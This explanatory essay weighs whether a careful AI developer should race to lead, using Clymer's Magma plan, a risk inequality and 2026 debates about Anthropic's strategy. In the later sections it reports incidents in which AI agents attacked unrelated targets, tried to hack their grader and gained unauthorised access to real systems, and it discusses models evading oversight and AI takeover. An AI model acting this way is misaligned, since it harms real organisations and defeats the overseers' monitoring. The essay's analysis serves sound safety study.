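# How a safety-focused AI developer could gain and keep a lead over less careful rivals

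## Clymer's plan for a responsible developer

Some leaders of the companies competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems believe that the technology could end in catastrophe. If a developer with this belief slows down to work on safety, less careful rivals may take the lead. If it speeds up to stay ahead, it may add to the danger, both through its own models and by pushing others to hurry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued about this dilemma in public for years. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI forgoes its benefits or leaves it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast is "reckless". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added that a leading company can do more to move others towards safer practices, "but being ahead also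 accelerates the field".

The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. A lead is how far one developer is ahead of another, usually measured in the months the second would need to catch up. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model, so a theft could eliminate a lead immediately.

The AI research speed-up is how many times faster AI software research goes because AI systems do part of it, so 3x means three times as fast. Software research here means finding better algorithms and designs, as opposed to buying more chips. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI models help to build better AI models, which then build better ones. People disagree about whether it has begun, partly because they define it differently. Amodei uses the term for AI's growing ability to build the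 next generation of AI, and wrote in September 2026 that this was starting to happen across the industry. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published earlier that year, uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic judged by that stricter standard that "we are not there yet".

Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) tries to work out what a developer in this position should do. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, posted it on 29 January on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. It concerns an imagined company called Magma. In *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) had already used that name, borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, for a company about to build world-changing AI.

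Clymer asks readers to treat the post as "an informal summary of a worldview" rather than a polished recommendation to AI companies. Unlike the safety frameworks that companies publish, it is not enforceable, and a company could not use it to justify its actions to outsiders. It is most like a playbook that developers will have to depart from as circumstances change.

### Assumptions and goals

Magma's only objective is to reduce extreme risks, meaning the risk that AI systems, or people using them, take power from democratic governments. It pursues this objective even when that requires dangerous actions. Clymer explains why such risks might outweigh everything else by imagining "a country of geniuses in a data center" thinking at 100 times human speed. Within a few years, they might invent technologies that would otherwise arrive in 2050, and whoever controlled the results, human or AI,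 would have overwhelming military force.

The other assumptions describe Magma's circumstances. It is within a few months of the frontier in early 2025, in a world much like the real one. AI systems will be able to automate AI research within three years. Better software alone might then lead to vastly superhuman AI within another year. Magma does not know how hard it will be to make powerful AI safe.

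The argument depends heavily on the short timeline. If automated research were fifteen years off, a company could drop back, do several years of safety work and still have time to regain the lead, and Magma's hurry would be much harder to defend. The argument also depends on uncertainty about how difficult safety is. Clymer thinks campaigns to shut down all AI development now are most promising in worlds where safety is very difficult, so someone confident of living in such a world has reason to reject the plan at the outset.

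The post's first goal for Magma is to reduce the risks from its own AI, which Clymer divides by cause. An AI system might cause a catastrophe directly, sabotage safety work, or leak key software. Thieves might also steal that software. Finally, the system's existence might put competitors under more pressure, so Magma has to count its effect on the race among the harms it does.

The second goal is to reduce the risks from everyone else's AI, and there are four broad ways to go about it:

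- limiting how much dangerous AI exists, for example by securing software against theft;
- making safety cheaper for other developers, for example by giving them Magma's research;
- making other developers want safety more, through example, evidence of danger, regulation and agreements;
- hardening the world against unsafe AI, for example by defending against new weapons.

Clymer also includes an unnumbered goal, which is to gain access to more powerful AI systems "to help advance the other goals". Capability is thus a means, and Magma wants strong models because they can do safety research, make the risks visible, and bring in money and influence. It can get them by improving its own software, selling products and attracting investment, merging with a leading company, or negotiating access to a leading company's internal systems. The last two routes would give Magma what it needs without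 its ever being first.

### Three heuristics

These goals compete for the same chips, staff and money, so Clymer offers three rules of thumb for dividing those resources. All three apply only until AI has sped up software research by about 3x.

The first is to scale AI capabilities about as fast as Magma can. Magma may do safety work in this period as long as the work slows it by no more than about 5%. This limit applies to delay, not to the safety budget. A company that ran at 95% of full speed for all three years of the plan would end up less than two months behind where it could have been.

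Clymer concedes that this "sure sounds reckless", but argues that speed brings resources early, while its drawbacks are still small. Models from before the 3x point are probably too weak to pose much extreme risk. Governments and companies also have little will to coordinate, so if Magma slowed down, other developers would probably keep going. Both claims are about early 2025. As models grow stronger, Clymer expects the drawbacks of speed to grow and its benefits to shrink.

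The second heuristic follows from the same reasoning. If today's models are fairly harmless and later ones will not be, Magma should spend most of its safety resources preparing for the later ones. It should still do some work on current models to keep its public standing and learn from real use.

The third heuristic is about what to prepare. Clymer ranks the options by how much they improve safety for the resources they require, how useful they are to other developers, and how much they benefit from an early start. Clymer, who describes these views as weakly held, ranks three kinds of work highest: raising awareness of the risks, preparing to get safety research out of AI systems, and preparing extreme security, above all for model weights.

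The case for getting AI to do safety research is that if AI assistance made research ten times as fast for eight months, those months would produce more than six years of ordinary progress. Most of the safety work that ever gets done might then happen in a short period near the end, and a company without good ways of checking the output would waste much of it. So Clymer would have Magma work beforehand on logging what AI agents do on its servers, helping people oversee code they did not write, and developing better tests of whether a model is safe.

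On awareness, Clymer complained that no AI company seemed to be saying clearly that developers might, within four years, build AI that could overpower humanity. That is less true now. In September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. This falls short of overthrowing governments, but the head of a frontier company said it publicly and gave a timeframe.

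### The threefold threshold

Clymer's plan changes once software research is 3x faster than was possible with the AI systems of 2024. Slowing down significantly is probably a mistake before that point and probably right at some point after it. Clymer says in a footnote that the number is "fairly arbitrary" and is there for concreteness. Clymer also guesses that a 3x speed-up in software research would raise the overall pace of AI progress by less, perhaps 1.5x.

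The best evidence on where a real company stands is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and Anthropic gave its researchers unusually deep access. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range about 1.3x to 3x) and thought AI was probably behind most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

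That 2x describes overall progress, so it needs converting to software progress before it can be compared with Clymer's 3x. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so the growth rates of the two add up. Call the ordinary growth from computing power *c* and from software *s*. If total growth doubles while *c* stays the same, software growth has to rise to 2*s* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times its old rate. If computing power normally contributes between half as much growth as software and an equal amount, software growth speeds up by 2.5x to 3x. Cotra reaches the same range, then widens it to 2x to 3x because nobody knows exactly how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

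The speed-up in researchers' labour is larger than the speed-up in software research, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the labour speed-up is the square of the software speed-up, or about 4x to 9x. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10x, because the easy discoveries come first and each new one takes more work. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. This is an estimate of personal output, and the company thought it somewhat too high. The matching speed-up in software research would be much smaller, so the poll is not evidence of a software speed-up of more than 3x.

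On these numbers, Anthropic in autumn 2026 was at or a little short of Clymer's threshold by the software measure, but past it by the overall measure, at 2x compared with a threshold of 1.5x. The two measures disagree because Clymer's figures imply that software contributes a smaller share of progress than Cotra's figures imply. The baselines also differ, and the threshold is so arbitrary that the exact reading hardly matters. More importantly, the period for which the plan gives firm advice seems to be ending, at least at one company. Clymer found rules for the period after it "more difficult to specify" and moved them to an appendix.

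### Three end points

The plan ends at the first of three outcomes, because after any of them Magma's staff would have far less influence or face a very different situation.

One goal is automated research, which Clymer calls "human researcher obsolescence". Magma would need to build an AI researcher that could finish the work of making superhuman AI safe as well as Magma's own staff could, but it would not need to build safe superhuman AI first. On this view, Magma can safely hand over the work if the AI agents are at least as trustworthy as human staff, taking into account the institutions that keep those staff in check, and at least as capable in everything that bears on safety, including something like wisdom.

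The post defines the first dangerous AI as a system that would carry more than about a 0.3% risk of extreme catastrophe if Magma did nothing except scale as fast as possible. Later, AI can automate all software development for AI, and Magma begins to defer to it on decisions about scaling. For a while, the staff might still discover that deferring was a mistake and recover from it. Eventually the systems become "superdangerous", meaning the risk would be above 50% if Magma did nothing except scale.

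Another end point is a coordinated pause, in which the frontier developers agree to halt for more than about four months. Clymer calls handing the creation of superhuman minds to newly invented AI agents "crazy", and hopes that society will agree. Clymer most prefers a long pause, if developers can achieve it.

The remaining one is self-destruction, in which Magma slows down alone and lets others overtake it decisively. This would free its resources for safety and might take some pressure off the companies in front. It would also make Magma's warnings of danger easier to believe, since it would have given up its place. A reader commenting under *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* argued that the right way to self-destruct is to spend all the remaining assets on safety research or lobbying. Another commenter doubted that self-destruction would persuade many others if the company was not in front.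 This reader put the chance that the major players would listen at perhaps 15% if OpenAI, then the leader, shut down after a dangerous incident and called on them to stop training, but thought they would ignore Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek. These are guesses, but they raise the possibility that self-destruction only works for a company in the lead, which the plan leaves largely unexplored.

### What the plan says about a lead

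Clymer starts by assuming that Magma, the responsible company, is near the frontier. He sees large benefits in staying "in the pack" of leading developers, but he doesn't say how many months ahead Magma should be or argue that it must win or dominate the field. He ranks highest an outcome in which nobody is racing.

One commenter thought that Magma sounded most like Anthropic, and both do advance capabilities while publishing safety work. They differ on the pause. Amodei regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues instead for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

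Despite its modest aims, the plan would leave Magma's motives hard to judge from outside. Until the 3x point, Magma gives up at most about 5% of its speed for safety, so a rival or a government would have little way of telling it apart from a company that simply wanted to win.

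## Whether a careful developer should try to lead

Anthropic and its critics disagree about whether a company like Magma should be near the front at all, and whether it should try to pull further ahead. They often weigh different effects, so it helps to put those effects into one inequality.

Suppose that some developer will be the first to build dangerous AI. If a rival gets there first, the risk of catastrophe is *r*. If the careful developer does, the risk is *s*, which should be lower. Trying to lead raises the careful developer's chance of being first by *D*. In that share of cases the world faces *s* instead of *r*, so total risk falls by *D* times the difference between them. Leading has side effects too. Rivals may copy the leader's safety practices, which lowers the risk by *b*. Everyone may also go faster, which leaves less time for safety work and raises the risk by *a*. Seeking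 the lead therefore reduces total risk if

*D* × (*r* − *s*) + *b* > *a*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that trying to lead raises the careful developer's chance of being first from 30% to 60%, so *D* is 30 points. Let *r* be 20%, *s* 10% and *b* 1 point. Displacing rivals then cuts risk by 30% of 10 points, which is 3 points, and copying cuts it by 1 more. Racing reduces overall risk only if the extra speed adds less than 4 points. If the careful developer is barely safer than its rivals, with *s* at 18%, the limit falls to 1.6 points.

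The risk *r* is that of the rival that would otherwise have been first, so overtaking a company that is just as careful gains nothing. The term *b* covers only the copying that happens because the developer leads, so it excludes any copying the developer could have brought about from second place.

### The case for leading

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* expects fast scaling to bring benefits that fit into the inequality. Better safety research lowers *s*, and influence over governments, the industry and the public raises *b*. Against these benefits, Clymer lists the direct risk from stronger models, the pressure on competitors, the diversion of chips and staff from safety, and a loss of credibility, since a company is less convincing when it warns about a race it has joined.

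The benefits of a stronger model level off. Past some point, it yields little more safety work because nobody can tell whether the work is reliable. It also does not quickly bring more chips or public influence, or make the demonstrations much more convincing. Anthropic is already at or near Clymer's 3x threshold, so this argument for leading will soon stop applying to it.

Amodei's own argument depends mainly on *b*. He uses "race to the top" to mean getting rivals to adopt safer practices by example and by competing for staff, customers and reputation. He says it "does not mean rushing to build safe AI faster" than others can build the unsafe kind. He describes three ways it could work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices can attract talented people, which pushes competitors to match those practices. Detailed public analyses of risk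 can help society oversee the industry.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many of the people Anthropic has hired came because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, he has more motive than anyone to believe it, and he does not name the practices. CA23 (2026) offers some support, though, in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the discussion site LessWrong, which grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

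Amodei says the race to the top still works to some extent from behind, just less powerfully. Job candidates might turn down OpenAI for a company slightly behind it if they admire that company's conduct. So part of what Amodei describes would happen without a lead and should not be counted in *b*. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the field, which raises *a*.

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, challenged Anthropic's record with a list of nine items. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's reply. The items include deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending to speed up AI research, and a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place". That comment is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that a race to the top can work even if the developer starting it is not in the lead.

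Amodei replied by listing choices that had cost Anthropic money. The company had backed SB 53, a California law on frontier AI safety, when regulation was unpopular. It had put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed its Mythos model, clashed with the US Department of War, supported export controls, and refused to sell to companies based in China. He called the chips and computing deals ordinary business, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better, including the comment about second place.

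Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, but suspects that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice. The list is decent evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but weaker evidence that it would give up its lead if keeping it conflicted with safety. Amodei says that the company has at many points given up "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead, though some people who have worked there remember it differently.

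### Acceleration and distrust

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to late summer 2026 and led a research infrastructure team there. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes the company's founders as sincere and its staff as altruistic, and gives the company a great deal of credit for its research, its work on regulation and its recent sacrifices. The letter still concludes that Anthropic's net effect on the world is hard to justify.

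Much of the reasoning concerns *a*. Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic has sped up the race by pushing the frontier itself and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. It has also helped Chinese developers catch up through distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. The usual reply is that OpenAI and Google would have raced each other anyway. That is plausible, but *a* counts only the speed that Anthropic added, and measuring that would require knowing how fast the others would have gone without it. In the invented example, 4 points of added risk would cancel the whole gain from leading.

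Zarkesh's more original objection concerns *r*. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it does not trust others to lead. If its staff came to think better of OpenAI, their work would become harder to defend, so they have a motive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Zarkesh admits to having felt this motive and to recognizing it clearly only after leaving. A company with this motive will tend to overestimate *r* and will then be slow to cooperate with the people it distrusts.

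The letter also describes how Anthropic's strategy drifted. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to regard pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh links this drift to changes in safety policy, including Anthropic's decision to remove its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Each step may have been reasonable given how fast rivals were moving. But if a company accepts a little more *a* whenever its rivals speed up, and they do the same in response, the total can grow well past what the company would have accepted at the start.

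Ivan Vendrov, who also used to work at Anthropic, is harsher. *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026) calls the company an organisation built to accumulate power as long as its people can still be seen, by themselves and others, as the good guys. Vendrov does not think they are faking, and says the company makes serious sacrifices to keep the story true. This objection bears on *s* because Clymer's extreme risks include takeovers by people as well as by AI. A developer could align its models perfectly and still pose a risk of human takeover, and its staff's good intentions would only partly protect against that.

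Other critics object to the race as a whole. On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, the research and advocacy group behind *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), joined others in stating publicly that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

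That could be true without refuting the case for leading. A company's share of the total danger is its chance of being first multiplied by the risk of catastrophe if it is. In another invented example, a developer with a 50% chance of being first and a 10% risk contributes 5 percentage points, while a rival with a 20% chance and a 20% risk contributes 4. The careful developer is then more likely to cause a catastrophe, but handing its place to the rival would still increase the total danger, because the rival's risk if first is twice as high.

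### Whether the "top" is high enough

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, attacks *b* directly in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races. He considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate". If so, copying it makes rivals only slightly safer and does nothing to reduce the harm from the extra speed. He likes the recruiting story but objects that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much recruits care about it.

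This disagreement is mainly about how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great if solving the problem mostly takes excellent operations and people who care, but that things look grim for everyone if it takes much more than that.

In the inequality, the gap between *r* and *s* is widest when safety is moderately hard. If safety is very easy, even careless developers succeed, and if it is nearly impossible, careful ones fail too. In both cases, who is first has little effect on the risk of accidents. It still matters for misuse, because that risk depends on the character of whoever controls the system, even when the system does exactly what they want. This may be why CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, accepts that it might be optimal if the risk of misaligned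 AI is negligible.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, objects to comparing racing with not racing, as the inequality does, because that takes the race as given. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, published under his online name (So8res, 2026), he does not claim to know whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone if you would do it more safely than others. But he is sure that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything in their power "to *change the circumstances*". He thinks Amodei falls short of this even in how he talks. In Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject when asked on television in September 2026 whether he believed AI could kill all humans, and came closest to an answer by saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

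Amodei has proposed a law with risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. But critics can cite a draft bill, also on Calvin's list, that Anthropic shared with Congress and that would have overridden significant parts of state law. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states are free to exceed. So Anthropic is trying to change the circumstances, though it is doubtful that it is doing everything in its power.

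Soares's demand does not necessarily mean that Anthropic should stop, but others conclude that it should. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replies to them in *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that careful companies must stop regardless of what their rivals do. Alexander wants a global pause and thinks it offers the best chance of survival. But if it fails, the outcome may depend on whether companies that take alignment seriously are ahead, and by how much. A company that stops alone gives up this fallback, and Alexander thinks it may gain an infinitesimally better chance of a global pause in return, or nothing. This is the *D* × (*r* − *s*) argument again, and it fails if the careful companies are not much safer than their rivals.

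### Whether the careful developer is safer

The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of 2026 is weaker evidence for Anthropic's side of this question than it first seems. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei says that individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and that the swarm tried to hack into the system that was grading it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the incident prompted Amodei's warning about a swarm taking over the internet. He also insists that this was not one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

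In four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four incidents. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe.

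The configuration mistake is a partial excuse, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may not realise that it is harming anyone. That excuse does not apply to a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. The runs do show that Anthropic's training had not removed the tendency.

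Comparing companies by their incidents is also unreliable, because a company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than one that searches a few thousand. CA23 still considers it obvious that Anthropic's models are less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways. If that is right, today's *s* is below today's *r*. But the inequality concerns the first dangerous AI, which neither company has built.

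Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses the danger from its own models. Its central claim about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade Anthropic's oversight unnoticed. Much else in the report depends on this claim, because if models cannot hide misbehaviour, finding no serious misbehaviour is good evidence that there is none. The limitations Anthropic lists include that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

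Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from the July 2026 models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

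This weakens the claim that *s* will be low. Limited capability is the one protection that is sure to disappear by the time AI is dangerous, and a company trying to lead is working to remove it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged the July models' catastrophic risk to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a sign that this protection was already disappearing. A rival with worse monitoring and weaker training would be more dangerous still, so the evidence doesn't show that *s* is as high as *r*. But it also does not yet support the large gap assumed in the invented example, where the rival's risk is double.

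### A model of the race

So far *r* and *s* have been fixed traits of companies. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, instead models a race in which a team's caution depends on its position. Each team gets a random skill level, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus its "enmity" if another team wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

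If two teams can see each other's skill, the weaker team can win only by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than the gap in skill. It will do this if it wants to win badly enough to accept the extra danger. The leader therefore lowers its own safety until undercutting it is no longer worthwhile, which happens when its safety equals the gap divided by enmity (up to a maximum of 1). With a gap of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Doubling the gap or halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60%.

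More teams can make the race more dangerous. If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each team's safety in the model equals the range of possible skill divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity. With a range of 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams can see each other's skill, the average risk rises from 50% to 67%, because teams in close races cut their safety sharply and the extra caution in lopsided races does not make up for it.

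The model gives a company like Anthropic reasons both for and against trying to lead. A large lead does leave room for safety, as supporters of leading hope, but a narrow lead leaves very little, and a careful company that joins the race adds a competitor. Enmity matters as much as the size of the lead, so if Zarkesh is right that the desire to lead feeds distrust of rivals, a company could widen its lead and lose the benefit through hostility. The model leaves out regulation, agreements, and the possibility that rivals copy good practices, which is central to Amodei's argument. Because the teams in the model cannot make agreements, its finding about knowledge does not count against companies sharing information as part of a deal to slow down.

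### Whether others would slow down too

Clymer's case for speed in early 2025 depended partly on the premise that other developers would keep going if Magma slowed down. *a* is small if the field moves at the same pace whatever one company does. But if one company's restraint could slow the others, racing gives up that chance, and *a* should include the loss.

The premise looks weaker now. In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, and rival chief executives backed a slowdown. By late November, Zarkesh wrote that several labs had publicly advocated pacing, and described OpenAI's publication of closely guarded training figures as "a true olive branch". This change fits the plan, because Clymer had expected willingness to coordinate to grow as AI became more dangerous.

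But these leaders supported a slowdown that everyone joins, while Clymer's premise was about slowing down alone. Amodei committed Anthropic unilaterally to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but left limits on the rate of progress to coordination between companies, parts of which would need government help for legal reasons. Each company also has an interest in how the industry measures the pace of progress. Zarkesh suspects that OpenAI may favour a measure that suits its own position, and worries that Anthropic will find it hard to trust its competitors or to accept any mechanism that sets it back relative to them.

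If developers might make a deal to slow down, a careful developer has a reason to stay among the leaders. A company near the front can offer restraint, which relieves pressure on the others, while a company far behind has little to give up. Trying to pull further ahead while the others are considering a slowdown is harder to justify, since it gives them a reason to doubt that the developer would keep to the deal.

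## How a lead is gained, measured and lost

### Measuring a lead

A developer that wants to stay near the front needs to know how far ahead or behind it is, and the usual measures give different results. The simplest measure is the gap between release dates. If one company releases a model in March and a rival releases an equally good one in June, the first company led by three months by this measure. But release dates depend on companies' decisions as well as their ability, so a company that holds back a strong model for testing looks further behind than it is.

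Benchmark scores measure ability more directly. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason at length before answering. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI released o3 16 days later. o3 scored 2.4 points higher, a lead of about two months at that rate. This estimate is uncertain, because Epoch AI's 90% range for Gemini's score is 4.7 points wide, or about four months of progress.

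A gap in points also equals fewer months when progress speeds up. If the frontier rises twice as fast, a gap of 3.5 points is a lead of only six weeks. Tests also run out of hard questions, after which two models can look equal even if one is far more capable. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which Anthropic notes was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. By November, METR's researchers were warning that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

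Neither method captures models that a company uses but has not released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the model before it. METR avoided this problem at Anthropic by recording when each model became available to most employees. The lead in internal models matters most for Clymer's plan, because the first dangerous AI will probably exist inside a company before anyone can buy it.

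### Leads in late 2026

In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei estimates that US frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He can see his own company's internal models but not his rivals'. He was also arguing that a six-week delay in training was a real sacrifice, which would look bigger if leads are short.

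Independent rankings also put the American leaders close together. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable first and Astra second, and the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. But in Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which tested both models on tasks from its own staff's work, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

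One possible reason for the difference is that some companies tune their models to benchmarks more than others do. METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9x using Anthropic's models alone, but 1.4x using every developer's models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thought that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks, or that METR's earlier figures might have been too low. If Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks, then benchmarks understate its position.

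### Revenue and chips

Companies pay for the next model largely by selling the current one. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for computing power, which produces better models, which bring in more revenue. Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at about ten times. At those rates, the faster-growing company would overtake a rival with three times its revenue in about a year.

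Selling models creates safety risks beyond misuse and the pressure it puts on competitors. In a footnote to *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, Clymer expects that the main new danger after the 3x point will be AI systems spreading capabilities by speeding up other researchers. A company that sells a model good at AI research therefore gives its rivals, including the careless ones, some of the speedup it gets from the model itself.

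Investors are another source of money, and Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026. The listing could make slowing down easier, because it brings in capital that does not depend on the next release. But it could also make slowing down harder, because new shareholders expect growth, and a falling share price would make the cost of any delay plain to them and to staff who own shares. Anthropic is partly protected by being a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes as an independent body designed to hold the company to its mission. These arrangements allow directors to put safety first but do not guarantee that they will. Anthropic announced a deliberate training delay within two weeks of the listing, but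 it may have made that decision earlier. A costly choice made under pressure from shareholders would be stronger evidence that the protections work.

Much of the money goes on chips, which train larger models and let researchers run more experiments. Outsiders can't easily see how a company divides its chips between capabilities and safety research. METR had planned to check this division at Anthropic, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

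Restricting a dangerous model does not necessarily free its chips for safety either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the computing power Astra-class models used in one kind of training fell by 59.2% in the week after the company tightened security around its Astra model on 7 August. Other models' use rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

Clymer's other route is to merge with a leading company or get access to its internal systems. This would avoid adding another competitor, but the leader would have to agree.

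### AI systems that do AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how much research their models do. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report with the same main title as the September one, OpenAI estimated how often agents finished researchers' tasks without anyone stepping in. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Agents' ability also varies by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models (inference).

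Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the share of its research and development work that Claude "led", meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The measure weights tasks by working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so nobody can use it to rank Anthropic against OpenAI.

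None of these figures shows that research has reached Clymer's 3x point. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and gave no help with the rest, people would still need 54% of the old time, so research would go about 1.9 times as fast. The real speedup could be higher because agents also help with tasks they cannot finish alone, or lower because supervising them takes time and their experiments have to wait for chips.

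Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work vary widely. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If 60% of a team with agents produces as much as the whole team without them, agents multiply output per person by about 1.7. Brinsa writes that in informal polls at Anthropic in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

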